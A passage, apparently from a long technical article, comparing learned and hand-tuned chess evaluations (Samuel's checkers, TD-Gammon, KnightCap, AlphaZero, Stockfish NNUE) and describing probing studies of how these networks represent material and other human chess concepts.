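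| Shaping bonus | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ based on material and zero in final positions | It has no influence on the best policy to remove. The learned value becomes V − Φ. |
| Plain reward | A payment for every move spent ahead in material | No. Better training makes the agent pursue the payment more effectively, and only a change to the reward removes it. |

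## Learned evaluations compared with hand-tuned ones

### Samuel, TD-Gammon and KnightCap

In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that learned part of its own evaluation. Samuel wrote 38 features of the board by hand, and the program used 16 at a time and learned their weights. It compared its direct score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead, then adjusted the weights to bring the direct score closer. It received no signal for winning or losing, so Samuel gave it a goal by fixing the weight on piece advantage, the checkers version of material. The program could learn which other features lead to winning pieces, but it couldn't learn that pieces matter less than Samuel thought. It became a better-than-average player. However, because its scores only had to agree with one another, they could drift away from what wins games. Long runs of self-play sometimes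 made the program worse, and Samuel had to reset its largest weight to zero before it would improve again.

Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used the result of the game as the training signal. His backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, trained a neural network through self-play to estimate the outcome. At first Tesauro chose only how the board was encoded as input, though later versions also took some hand-made features. After 1.5 million games of self-play, one version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

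TD-Gammon also changed how people open backgammon games. With an opening roll of 4-1, experts usually put a lone checker on their own five-point. Holding that point is valuable, but the opponent may hit the lone checker and send it back to the start. TD-Gammon preferred to move up one of its two rearmost checkers instead. Experts checked this by playing the positions out many times, and the older move almost vanished from tournaments. They had overrated an early claim to a good point, which TD-Gammon's evaluation, learned from game results, gave less weight.

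KnightCap, a chess program that Jonathan Baxter, Andrew Tridgell and Lex Weaver built in the late 1990s, used a weighted sum of hand-made features, with nearly 6,000 weights. At the start, a pawn was worth 1, a knight 4, a bishop 4, a rook 6 and a queen 12, and every other weight was zero. The program played on an internet chess server and adjusted its weights after each game, working back from the result through the positions its search had reached. In 308 games over three days, its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, roughly from club player to expert. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver attributed part of this speed to the sensible starting piece values. Training could shift credit from material to other features, but only to features that people had listed.

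### Piece values from AlphaZero's games

AlphaZero started with neither piece values nor a list of features, so its games offer a fairly independent check on the human numbers. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained it from scratch on standard chess and on nine variants, each with one small change to the rules. Each version played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. The researchers then predicted the results of those games from piece counts alone, with the formula

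g = tanh(w₀ + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅),

where d₁ to d₅ are the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They chose the weights that made the average of (z − g)² smallest, z being the result, and divided them all by the pawn's weight.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human convention, standard chess | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
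| Standard chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can also move backwards | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns can advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

These learned values do not discount material in standard chess. Every piece's value is slightly above the conventional one, and only the rook's falls outside the range that human writers have proposed.

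The fit uses only piece counts, however, so the weights on material also reflect whatever tends to accompany it, as happened with the material lead in the simplified game with king safety. The fit also predicts game results, whereas value regression predicts the network's value output. Both would give the same weights if the value function were exact, but AlphaZero's network is not exact, so the table describes what training was moving the network towards. McGrath and colleagues' regressions on the value output during training give evidence of how close it got.

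Piece values in the variants are measured in pawns, so they fall when the pawn gets stronger. When pawns can move sideways, the knight and bishop each lose about 41% of their value, the rook 47% and the queen 38%. Put more simply, the pawn became 1.6 to 1.9 times as strong relative to the other pieces. Tomašev and colleagues had noticed the same thing in the games, where players often exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns.

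A piece is worth what it contributes to winning under a particular set of rules. Shannon's formula would still score a knight at three pawns in the sideways game, since nothing in it refers to the rules or to winning. AlphaZero could learn new values with the same training procedure, but it had to train a new network for each variant. A network trained on standard chess would start the new game with its old piece values and keep them until enough results had corrected them, because its estimates reflect the usefulness of material only as far as its training games do.

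One variant, in which players can capture their own pieces, gives some evidence of how AlphaZero treats a spare queen when it is winning. AlphaZero captured at least one of its own pieces in 52.5% of games. Most of these pieces were pawns, which it removed to open lines, but about 1% were queens. Tomašev and colleagues describe the queen captures as mostly unnecessary moves in positions that were already winning, and they point out that AlphaZero had no incentive to win quickly. A program that added nine points for a queen would avoid such moves. AlphaZero's network may still have given the queen a small value, because search also helped choose the moves and the differences between values are tiny near a certain win.

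### NNUE and the scores it learned from

Stockfish allows a cleaner comparison, because for three years it contained both a hand-tuned evaluation and a learned one, and could run its search with either. The learned evaluation, NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network", with the initials reversed), came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers added it in August 2020, and version 12 was the first full release to include it. In a test of 60,000 games, the program with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against the same program with the hand-tuned formula, a gain of about 93 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. The developers summarised their tests as a gain of more than 80 points; an 80-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 61%. The program improved even though the network took longer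 to compute than the formula and so slowed the search.

NNUE's input is a long list of yes-or-no facts of the form "my king is on this square and there is a piece of this type on that square". According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish 14 has 45,056 of them from each side's point of view, one for each combination of 11 piece types, 64 squares for the piece and 64 for the king. At most 32 can be true at once. Each true fact adds its own list of learned numbers to a running total. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the list for its old square and adds the one for its new square instead of recomputing the whole total. This makes the network fast enough for a program that searches millions of positions a second.

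The total then passes through a few small layers. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) explains that Stockfish has eight separate sets of these layers and picks one according to how many pieces are left on the board. The paper also describes a shortcut that adds a single learned number for each true fact directly to the output.

The shortcut has the same form as a traditional table that gives each piece a value and a bonus for its square. People chose that form, but training sets the numbers. The shortcut lets NNUE represent material using almost none of its capacity, so by the earlier argument about capacity, the network should keep a sizeable weight on material however much else it learns.

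The network's training data matters because a network that imitates a human formula would be poor evidence against that formula. The first training sets came from the formula. According to Towards Data Science's *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2*, the developers generated random positions, had the hand-tuned version of Stockfish score them with a shallow search, and trained the network to predict those scores. Samuel's program had learned from its own search in much the same way.

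A network trained to imitate search scores can still learn to discount a proxy such as material. In Morphy's game, a one-move search finds mate after Black has captured the queen. A network trained on that search's score learns that the position is won, and it must use something other than material to predict that score. But when the search is too shallow to reach the benefit of a sacrifice, the formula's mistake enters the training target and the network learns it.

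Game results can correct some of this. According to the TalkChess forum post *TL;DR*, the usual NNUE target mixes the search score, converted to an expected result, with the actual result of the game. Suppose the search score has a weight of 0.75 and the game result 0.25. If the search gives a side that has sacrificed a knight an expected score of 0.2, and that side goes on to win, the target is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4. If the sacrificing side keeps winning from positions of this kind, the network's estimate settles well above what the formula and search would give.

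The hand-tuned formula lost most of its influence over the training targets in 2021. That June, JWmer (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724*, recorded a new default network trained on self-play data from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built by volunteers on AlphaZero's design. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) confirmed this. The immediate improvement was only about 3 Elo. Connor McMonigle wrote in the forum thread *NNUE training set generation* that Leela had supplied the scores for most of the positions behind Stockfish 14's network. Another contributor added that the developers trained recent networks from earlier ones instead of from scratch. The old formula may therefore have left traces in the starting weights, though training on so many other scores would have weakened them.

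Stockfish's developers trained version 18 on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, according to the release notes. For version 19, released in 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored all of them with one strong Leela network. Stockfish's current evaluation is thus a small, fast approximation of Leela's evaluation, which Leela learned by AlphaZero's method.

People still influence what the network can easily detect by choosing its inputs. Version 18 added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and it became more accurate. Version 19 dropped the redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns. The hand-tuned formula also had a term for threats, but people chose or tuned its weight, which is now learned in training.

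### How the hand-tuned evaluation disappeared

For a while Stockfish chose between the two evaluations based on material. Later in August 2020, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*, the developers had the program use the network for positions with roughly balanced material and the faster hand-tuned formula for the rest. A player who is a rook down usually loses, so precision seemed less necessary in unbalanced positions, and the program ran up to 10% faster.

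The developers deleted the formula in July 2023 because it made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code and added almost nothing to its strength, as they explained in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. Removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by about 2 Elo in three tests of 100,000 games each. This small loss is weak evidence about the formula's quality, because Stockfish by then used it only to score positions that a large material difference had nearly decided. In a passage quoted in the Lichess post *SF wiki exploration*, the project estimated that Stockfish would be about 250 Elo weaker if the formula replaced the network everywhere, which means an expected score of 19% against the version with the network.

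Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the formula, had a second, smaller network for easily decided positions. A hand-written material count determined which network to use. In Stockfish's evaluation code from early 2026, the small network evaluated a position if the material difference exceeded 962 units, or between four and five pawns. If its score was near zero, the large network evaluated the position again.

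This rule used material only to save time, but it could still cause errors. A fortress is a defensive set-up that the side with less material can hold indefinitely. *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (anematode, 2026) mentions a game in which Stockfish appeared to misjudge a fortress because the material difference sent every position to the small network. If that network scored the stronger side as clearly winning, Stockfish skipped the second check. The developers removed the small network in May 2026, even though this weakened Stockfish by about 3 Elo in fast games. Six days later, Nurnberg (2026) deleted the hand-written material balance because it was no longer needed (*Dev Builds » 20260510-0944*).

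The early-2026 code used material in one other place, to scale the network's score. This step did not involve the small network, so it has probably survived into version 19. It multiplies the score by (77,871 + M) / 77,871, where M is the total material of both sides. The factor is about 1.32 with all the pieces on the board and 1 with bare kings. Since M counts both sides, the factor does not reward one side for having more material than the other. If the network's own estimate stays the same, a winning side gets a slightly higher score for keeping pieces on the board, and exchanging queens lowers its score by 5% to 7%.

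The same code multiplies the shortcut's output, which is mostly piece values, by 125 and the later layers' output by 131, then divides the sum by 128. It shrinks the result when the two disagree. If the shortcut gives −1,000 and the layers +1,500, as might happen after a good sacrifice, the combined score is about +559, and the disagreement reduces it by 14% to +482. So Stockfish gives slightly less weight to the part that resembles material, and gives a more cautious score when the layers conflict with it. But training determines how the evaluation is split between the two parts, so 125 and 131 don't measure how much the program discounts material overall.

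### Stockfish's two evaluations side by side

Pálsson and Björnsson studied version 14.1, which still had both evaluations. Its network came after the change to Leela's data. They took 100,000 random positions from a Leela dataset and scored each with the formula and with NNUE, without search. They then fitted weighted sums of human concepts to both sets of scores.

With piece counts as the concepts, both evaluations gave values close to the textbook ones. Measured in pawns, the other pieces were worth slightly more than their textbook values in the formula, especially the queen, and slightly less in NNUE. In both, these pieces lost value relative to pawns as the game went on. The choice between minimising squared and absolute errors changed the values slightly but not the pattern. On this measure, NNUE mildly discounts pieces relative to the formula, or equivalently, rates pawns more highly.

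Pálsson and Björnsson used Shapley values for the terms of the hand-tuned formula. Shapley values divide the credit for a prediction among the features used to make it. Suppose material alone explains 50% of the variation in a score, king safety alone explains 30%, and both together explain 60%. Material adds 50 percentage points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 40. King safety adds 30 or 10, so its value is 20, and the two values add up to 60. The table gives the Shapley values as fractions of the total variation, and its last column divides NNUE's values by their sum.

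| Term in the formula | Hand-tuned | NNUE | NNUE, share of the explained part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 55% |
| Winnable (adjusts for endings that are hard to win) | 0.147 | 0.187 | 25% |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 3% |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 5% |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 | 7% |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 | 3% |
| Seven other terms | 0.038 | 0.013 | 2% |
| Sum | 1.000 | 0.749 | 100% |

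Relative to the other human terms, material matters almost as much in NNUE as in the hand-tuned formula. It accounts for 55% of what those terms explain in NNUE and 57% in the formula. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that NNUE puts less weight on material, and the figure for material does fall from 0.573 in the formula to 0.412 in NNUE. But it falls mainly because the terms explain the formula perfectly and NNUE only in part, which lowers the figure for nearly every term.

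How much the terms fail to capture is uncertain. Their Shapley values add up to 75%, which should be the share of variation that all the terms explain together, but the paper also reports that a weighted sum of the terms explains less than half. The "winnable" term has a smaller regression weight for NNUE than for the formula but a larger Shapley value, so it supports no firm conclusion about which evaluation takes more account of unwinnable endings.

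King safety shows a much clearer drop, to less than a quarter of its former value. The network discounted the formula's count of attackers and shelter squares, but it seems to have found a better measure of the same danger. Pálsson and Björnsson examined by hand positions in which the two evaluations gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. The formula often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king at once, while NNUE's evaluation reflected more realistically whether the attack would succeed. NNUE was also better at recognising forks (attacks on two pieces at the same time), mating attacks and pawns that would promote several moves later. These examples show what kind of disagreement occurs but not how common it is, because the researchers selected positions where the evaluations disagreed.

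To find out where the concepts appear in the network, Pálsson and Björnsson trained linear probes on its input and on the output of its first layer. Every concept was easier to predict after the first layer. The "winnable" term improved more than fourfold, and space, a minor term, hardly at all. They then ran separate probes for the eight ranges of piece count:

- Probes predicted material well in every range.
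- They predicted passed pawns and the "winnable" term better as pieces left the board.
- King safety and threats were hard to predict throughout. They did relatively better early in the game and again near the end, in the range with the second-fewest pieces.

Material is thus easy to read from the network at every stage, even in positions where it has little influence on the score. Pálsson later found only a moderate correlation between how well a probe predicts a concept and how much the concept matters to the output.

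Averages over 100,000 positions also don't show how much a piece's value varies. Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, added a display to Stockfish that takes a single position, removes each piece in turn, evaluates the position without it, and reports the difference. A knight that guards the king may be valued at far more than three pawns, and one stuck in a corner at far less. These values can be odd, though, because removing a piece may leave a position unlike any in the training data.

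NNUE's evaluation accounts for threats even though the network doesn't predict moves, so move prediction isn't required for learning such tactical knowledge. McGrath and colleagues had found similar knowledge in AlphaZero's network and suggested that it arose because the network learns to predict moves as well as results. NNUE's training targets did, however, include scores from search, so some of what looks like foresight in a static evaluation may come from searches that other programs had carried out.

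### AlphaZero's sacrifices against Stockfish 8

The best-known evidence that learned programs discount material is a set of games AlphaZero won against Stockfish 8, when Stockfish still relied entirely on its hand-tuned formula. In one game from the 2017 match, AlphaZero had White and gave up a pawn by move eight. On move 47, already two points behind, it gave a rook for a knight. A material count then put Black comfortably ahead, 25 points to 21, but nine of Black's points were for a queen that could hardly move because it was shut in the corner behind its own pawns. Stockfish eventually gave the queen up for a rook, and AlphaZero won.

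Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero and Stockfish play 100 games at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the conditions. Stockfish normally spends more time on moves that need it, which the fixed limit prevented. It ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already searched. The version used was also a year old. AlphaZero ran on specialised chips that Stockfish couldn't use, so there was no obvious way to equalise the hardware. The ten games that Silver and colleagues published were all AlphaZero wins.

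The 2018 journal version reported 1,000 games between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. These results settle the objection that AlphaZero won only because of poor settings, but they don't show that each sacrifice was sound. A sacrifice can succeed because the opponent overrates its extra material and defends badly, and Stockfish 8 was that type of opponent.

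Nor does a sound sacrifice show which part of the program discounted material. Imagine three programs that can either give up a knight for an attack or play a quiet move:

| Program | Network's value just after the sacrifice | Value after search | Value of the quiet move after search | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.10 | Sacrifice |
| B | −0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 | Sacrifice |
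| C | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.60 | Sacrifice |

Program A's network rates the attack above the lost knight straight away. Program B's network counts the knight as a serious loss, but its search follows the attack until it wins the material back. Program C never finds any compensation and sacrifices the knight because the alternative is worse. All three play the same move, but only A's network has discounted the knight. AlphaZero's policy output decides which moves the search examines most, so it may also have led the search to a sacrifice that the value output alone would have rejected.

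One can separate these explanations by reading the value output just before and just after the sacrifice with search turned off, or by keeping the search the same and swapping the evaluation. Stockfish's test in August 2020 swapped the evaluation, so it is better evidence than the AlphaZero matches that a learned evaluation judges positions more accurately than the formula. It didn't measure how much of the gain came from treating material differently. In AlphaZero's matches, the search and the evaluation both differed from Stockfish's, and AlphaZero examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. It must therefore have relied heavily on its network, but the network guides which moves to examine as well as estimating who is winning. The network also learns from games that AlphaZero plays with search, so any discount on material in the network may have originated in search.

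## Probing chess networks for material and other human concepts

Studying a network by itself separates its contribution from that of search. McGrath and colleagues did this for AlphaZero. They trained it for a million steps and saved checkpoints along the way. For each checkpoint, they tested which human concepts a probe could read from the activations and how strongly each concept predicted the value output. Their preprint appeared in 2021, and a journal version with more training runs followed in 2022.

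### How the probes worked

AlphaZero's network processes the board in 20 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 activations, 256 for each of the 64 squares. For every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint, the researchers trained a separate probe,

g(z) = wᵀz + b,

where z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a side can capture the enemy queen, the probe also converts the sum into a probability. Training picks the w and b that minimise

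(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|).

The first part is the average squared error over N positions, where cₙ is the true value of the concept in position n. In the second part, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and λ sets how strongly the probe is penalized for it. This penalty makes the probe sparse, so most weights are zero and the probe relies on a few activations. A sparse probe is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data, but it can miss a concept that the network spreads over many activations.

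McGrath and colleagues took their positions from 100,000 human games, drawn at random from the archive of the chess publisher ChessBase, and removed duplicate positions. They used up to 100,000 positions to train each probe, 30,000 to choose λ and 30,000 to test it. They got 93 concepts by splitting the terms of Stockfish 8's formula by side and stage of the game, and added 116 of their own, including forks, pins and passed pawns.

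For numerical concepts, the test score is r², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. A score of 0.75 means the probe's squared error is a quarter of the error from guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means no mistakes.

A probe might score well even if training had taught the network nothing, so the study included controls. One set of probes used the board input directly, which shows how much the network's computation adds. Another set, trained to predict random numbers, scored zero everywhere, so the probes could not simply fit any target. The untrained network at step 0 is a further baseline, because even random weights turn the board into a longer list of numbers, which could by itself make a concept easier for a probe to detect.

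For each concept, the researchers plotted the test score against layer and training step. They used the same positions throughout, so any change in the score comes from the network.

### What the probes found

Probes of AlphaZero for Stockfish 8's total score did poorly at first, improved after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. AlphaZero was not trained on Stockfish's scoring formula, but some agreement was inevitable because both estimate who is winning.

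Many other concepts became readable rather suddenly, at around 32,000 steps. In the trained network, their scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then stayed level. The rise is gradual partly because each layer combines information only from nearby squares, so a bishop's long diagonal takes several layers to work out. McGrath and colleagues saw this directly when they split the activations into recurring patterns without using human labels. One pattern in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and one in the third layer gave the number of enemy pieces that could reach each square.

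The probe score for whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn kept rising through the whole network. The network therefore computes at least one move ahead before any search begins. Probes predicted some other concepts poorly at every layer. Most of these concerned pawns, and the penalty on probe weights may lower their scores the most because pawns are numerous.

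A second training run gave closely matching plots, although separate runs of AlphaZero can end up favouring very different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four fully trained networks gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%.

### The fall in the later layers

In well-trained networks, by contrast, the scores for three Stockfish terms (threats, imbalance and material) peaked in an early layer and then dropped steeply. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether later layers discard the information after using it or keep it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Either way, they thought the concepts were probably intermediate steps that did not feed directly into the value or the choice of move.

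The later layers of the trained network hold the ordinary material balance in a compact form, even though Stockfish's material score becomes harder to read there. Stockfish's score includes adjustments that depend on the position. The researchers also probed for the plain total, with the conventional 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9 points. They could read each side's total from the input and from every layer at every stage of training. The difference between the two totals was hard to read before training, but in trained networks it became easier to read in deeper layers.

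The penalty on weights would explain why a probe can read both sides' material totals from the input but not the difference between them. To read one side's total exactly, a probe needs weights of 9, 5, 3 and 3 for queens, rooks, bishops and knights on all 64 squares, and a weight of 1 for pawns on the 48 squares where they can stand. These weights add up to 1,328, which gives a penalty of about 4 at the lowest setting the researchers tried, λ = 0.003. If totals vary over a game with a standard deviation of 10 points, guessing the average leaves a squared error of 100, far more than the penalty for an exact reading. Reading the difference takes twice as much weight, so the penalty is about 8. If the difference has a standard deviation of only 2 points, guessing the average leaves a squared error of 4, which is less than the penalty. A probe for the difference can then succeed only if the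 network supplies it in a few activations.

The locations of the pieces also seem to survive. After the first layer, each layer adds its result to a copy of the previous layer's activations, so information persists unless something cancels it. The network also needs the locations of its own pieces to give probability to legal moves. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested the end of the network with a related method, looking for a direction in the activations that ranks positions with a given piece above positions without it. These rankings were correct 99% of the time in the last layer before the network splits into its two outputs, and 98% and 95% of the time in two layers of the value branch, compared with 50% for guessing. For Stockfish's terms, the figures were only 73% to 77%. The value branch therefore still receives good information about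 the pieces, although these results don't show how it uses that information.

The mismatch with Stockfish on threats developed during training. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues note that Stockfish's threat score became easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations as the network improved, then harder as it grew stronger still. Yet probes predicted specific threats well, such as the capture of a queen or a mate in one, so the network evidently detects threats. It may value them differently from Stockfish, or it may spread the calculation over too many activations for a sparse probe to recover.

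### When a queen is about to fall

McGrath and colleagues took the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network and examined the worst 0.05% of its errors. In 12 of these positions the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take the black queen. This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint the researchers tried, so they had not searched for a striking example.

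If Black has just taken White's queen and White can take Black's in return, a piece count puts White nine points behind. Stockfish's formula also scores the position badly for White, but this does no harm because Stockfish plays out pending captures before it applies the formula. AlphaZero's search doesn't do this and can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network needs to account for the recapture. The probe had learned from ordinary positions how the activations relate to Stockfish's score, and it predicted that score wrongly where the activations already reflected the coming loss of Black's queen.

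Here the network's valuation of a piece depends on context in a simple way. A queen that the opponent can take on the next move is worth much less than nine points. Recognizing this requires looking only a move or so ahead. Judging a real sacrifice requires much more foresight, because the compensation may take twenty moves to arrive.

### The weight of material in the value output

A network can represent a concept that has little influence on its value output. To estimate that influence, McGrath and colleagues applied value regression to each checkpoint, again with 100,000 positions from human games, and tested the fit on another 30,000.

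They chose the weights that minimised the average absolute error, because minimising squared error gave systematically lower piece weights. Exchanges in progress are a likely cause. Suppose one side is a queen ahead in ten positions, and the network's value is 0.9 in nine of them and 0 in the tenth, where the opponent is about to recapture. Minimising absolute error gives the median, 0.9, while minimising squared error gives the mean, 0.81. The regression applies a tanh function to the weighted piece counts, so these values correspond to queen weights of 1.47 and 1.13, the second 23% lower for the same network.

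One version of the regression used only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens as concepts, and the researchers left out positions where both sides had the same number of each. Measured in pawns, the piece values settled close to the conventional ones after 128,000 steps. The values that Tomašev and colleagues fitted to the results of AlphaZero's games were also close to the conventional ones, so the network had learned what those results showed about the average worth of the pieces.

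The other version used six of Stockfish's terms: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats. The researchers divided each term by its standard deviation, so each weight measures the effect of a typical difference in that term. The table combines timings from the preprint and the journal version. For the journal version, McGrath and colleagues used three training runs and reported confidence intervals.

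| Training steps | Weights in the fit to the value output |
|---|---|
| 0 | None differs reliably from zero |
| 2,000 | Material and space become detectable |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility become detectable but stay small |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | Material gains most of its weight, with a clear rise from about 16,000 |
| 32,000 onwards | King safety, threats and mobility rise substantially; imbalance briefly gets a small weight, which returns to about zero |

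Material came first, as expected of a feature that is easy to compute and a good predictor. Space kept a low weight throughout.

Imbalance is the closest thing to a human concept that AlphaZero dropped. It has almost no weight in the value output, and probes cannot recover it from the last layers. But the term covers only what particular combinations of pieces add to their separate values, such as the bonus for a pair of bishops, and material itself kept its weight in the same fit.

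### Did material lose importance later in training?

ChessBase's 2021 news article on the study by McGrath and colleagues reproduces the graph of the weights and says that material becomes important early but "decreases in importance later in training" as king safety and other sophisticated concepts become more important. Both versions of the paper say only that the network largely learned the importance of material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps "and then refined" it, which could mean a change in either direction.

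A concept's importance might fall only relative to that of other concepts. If material's weight stays at 0.5 while king safety's rises from 0.1 to 0.3, material's share of their combined weight drops from 83% to 63%, but an extra rook changes the value output as much as before. All the weights can also rise or fall together if the network's estimates become more or less extreme.

If the weight on material itself did fall, correlated features could explain it, as in the simplified game with king safety. Once the network recognises safe kings and active pieces directly, material loses the credit it had been getting for them. The network would then be assigning credit more accurately, and material could still matter.

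Normalisation can't produce a trend, because the researchers divided by the same standard deviations at every checkpoint, but it does complicate comparisons between concepts. For example, if material had a standard deviation of 200 centipawns and king safety one of 50, equal weights in the graph would mean that a centipawn of king safety moved the value output four times as much as a centipawn of material, whereas Stockfish's formula counts the two equally. Material could therefore have the largest weight in the graph and still count for less, relative to the other concepts, than it does in the formula.

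The use of human games matters more. Good players rarely lose a piece for nothing and play on, so many material differences in such a sample come with compensation or occur in the middle of an exchange. Suppose half of the positions with an extra knight are like that. An early network might add 0.6 for the knight everywhere. A later one might add 0.9 where the knight is a real advantage and nothing where the opponent has full compensation, which averages 0.45. The average has fallen by a quarter, even though the later network values the knight more highly where it is a real advantage. In a sample with more one-sided positions, the average could rise.

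The piece values also don't show how much weight AlphaZero gives material as a whole against everything else, because the researchers divided them by the value of a pawn. If the network halved the weight of every piece and pawn, the ratios would stay at 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9. The return to conventional values therefore shows only that AlphaZero ranks the pieces as people do.

### Kramnik's assessment of successive versions

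The study also included a judgement of the games themselves. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between successive checkpoints, 100 for each pairing, and described how the two sides differed. He did this before he saw the other results, so the regressions could not have influenced what he noticed. The scores come from the journal version by McGrath and colleagues:

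| Pairing | Wins for the later version | Wins for the earlier version | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 steps against 16,000 | 100 | 0 | The earlier version misjudges material in complex positions and loses it in exchanges |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 79 | 1 | The later version judges king safety better when material is unbalanced |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | 52 | 8 | The later version judges much better which attacks will succeed |

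The order in Kramnik's descriptions matches the regressions, with material before king safety. The version at 64,000 steps made long-term sacrifices that the version at 32,000 steps underestimated. The version at 128,000 steps sometimes accepted such sacrifices, defended well, kept the extra material and won. This last version, the strongest, was better at telling when material was worth having, not simply less willing to take it. An average weight for material cannot show this difference.

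These games involved search, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the value output, but they do suggest why AlphaZero learns about compensation late. An untrained policy output gives every move about the same probability, so the simulations spread out over many shallow lines. As training concentrates the probability on fewer moves, the same number of simulations reaches further ahead. McGrath and colleagues used this to explain Kramnik's impression that AlphaZero learns tactics, which gain an advantage within a few moves, before positional play. Likewise, a sacrifice that brings an advantage only after twenty moves is given little value until the program can search that far or play on to that point.

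To test Kramnik's impression, the researchers had each pair of checkpoints play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the tactical games and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. The differences were small but in the expected direction, and the researchers called them circumstantial evidence.

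### Human concepts in a chess transformer

Human concepts fade in the deeper layers of at least one other chess network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million parameters and 18 layers. It plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six strategic concepts: control of the centre, knight outposts (secure advanced squares), open lines, and three kinds of pawn play.

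Most of the positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 chess problems that experts have sorted by theme. Lomasov's team added 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random arrangement, so memorised openings are useless. The concepts mean the same thing in Chess960, so a probe that has learned a concept, and not just familiar arrangements of pieces, should still work there.

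With the best of three probing methods, accuracy was 77% to 86% on standard positions, depending on the concept. When Lomasov and colleagues took probes trained on standard positions and tested them on Chess960, accuracy was 71% to 77%. They describe the loss as 10–20%, but their table shows drops of 1 to 12 percentage points across the three methods. They conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract grasp of the concepts. However, the probes also learned from standard positions, so part of the drop could come from patterns in the probes rather than the model.

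The effect of depth was larger. Accuracy was about 70% to 85% in layers 2 to 5 and 50% to 65% in layer 15. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers call the deep layers "alien", but the two explanations for the fall in AlphaZero also apply here. If the later layers kept the concepts in a more complicated form, a more flexible probe should recover them. The most flexible of the three methods, a small neural network that could use all the activations in a layer, did worse than both simpler probes on every concept. However, it may have had too little data, with only about a hundred standard examples of each theme.

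Human concepts do not seem to fade in all strong chess networks. Schut and colleagues probed AlphaZero for themes from the same test suite and could identify them in its last layers 90% to 92% of the time. Lomasov adapted his best method from theirs, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the networks than with the probes, although the two teams chose different sets of themes.

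Material was not among the six concepts, so the transformer study is more relevant to the probing method than to how networks value pieces. It is a reason not to treat a concept's fading from late layers as evidence that the network has stopped using it, since a strong player needs open lines and outposts whether or not a probe can find them near the output.

### Concepts taught to four grandmasters

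Probes can find only the concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to extract new ones. They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the line of play that search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for the sparsest vector v that satisfied

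v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t,

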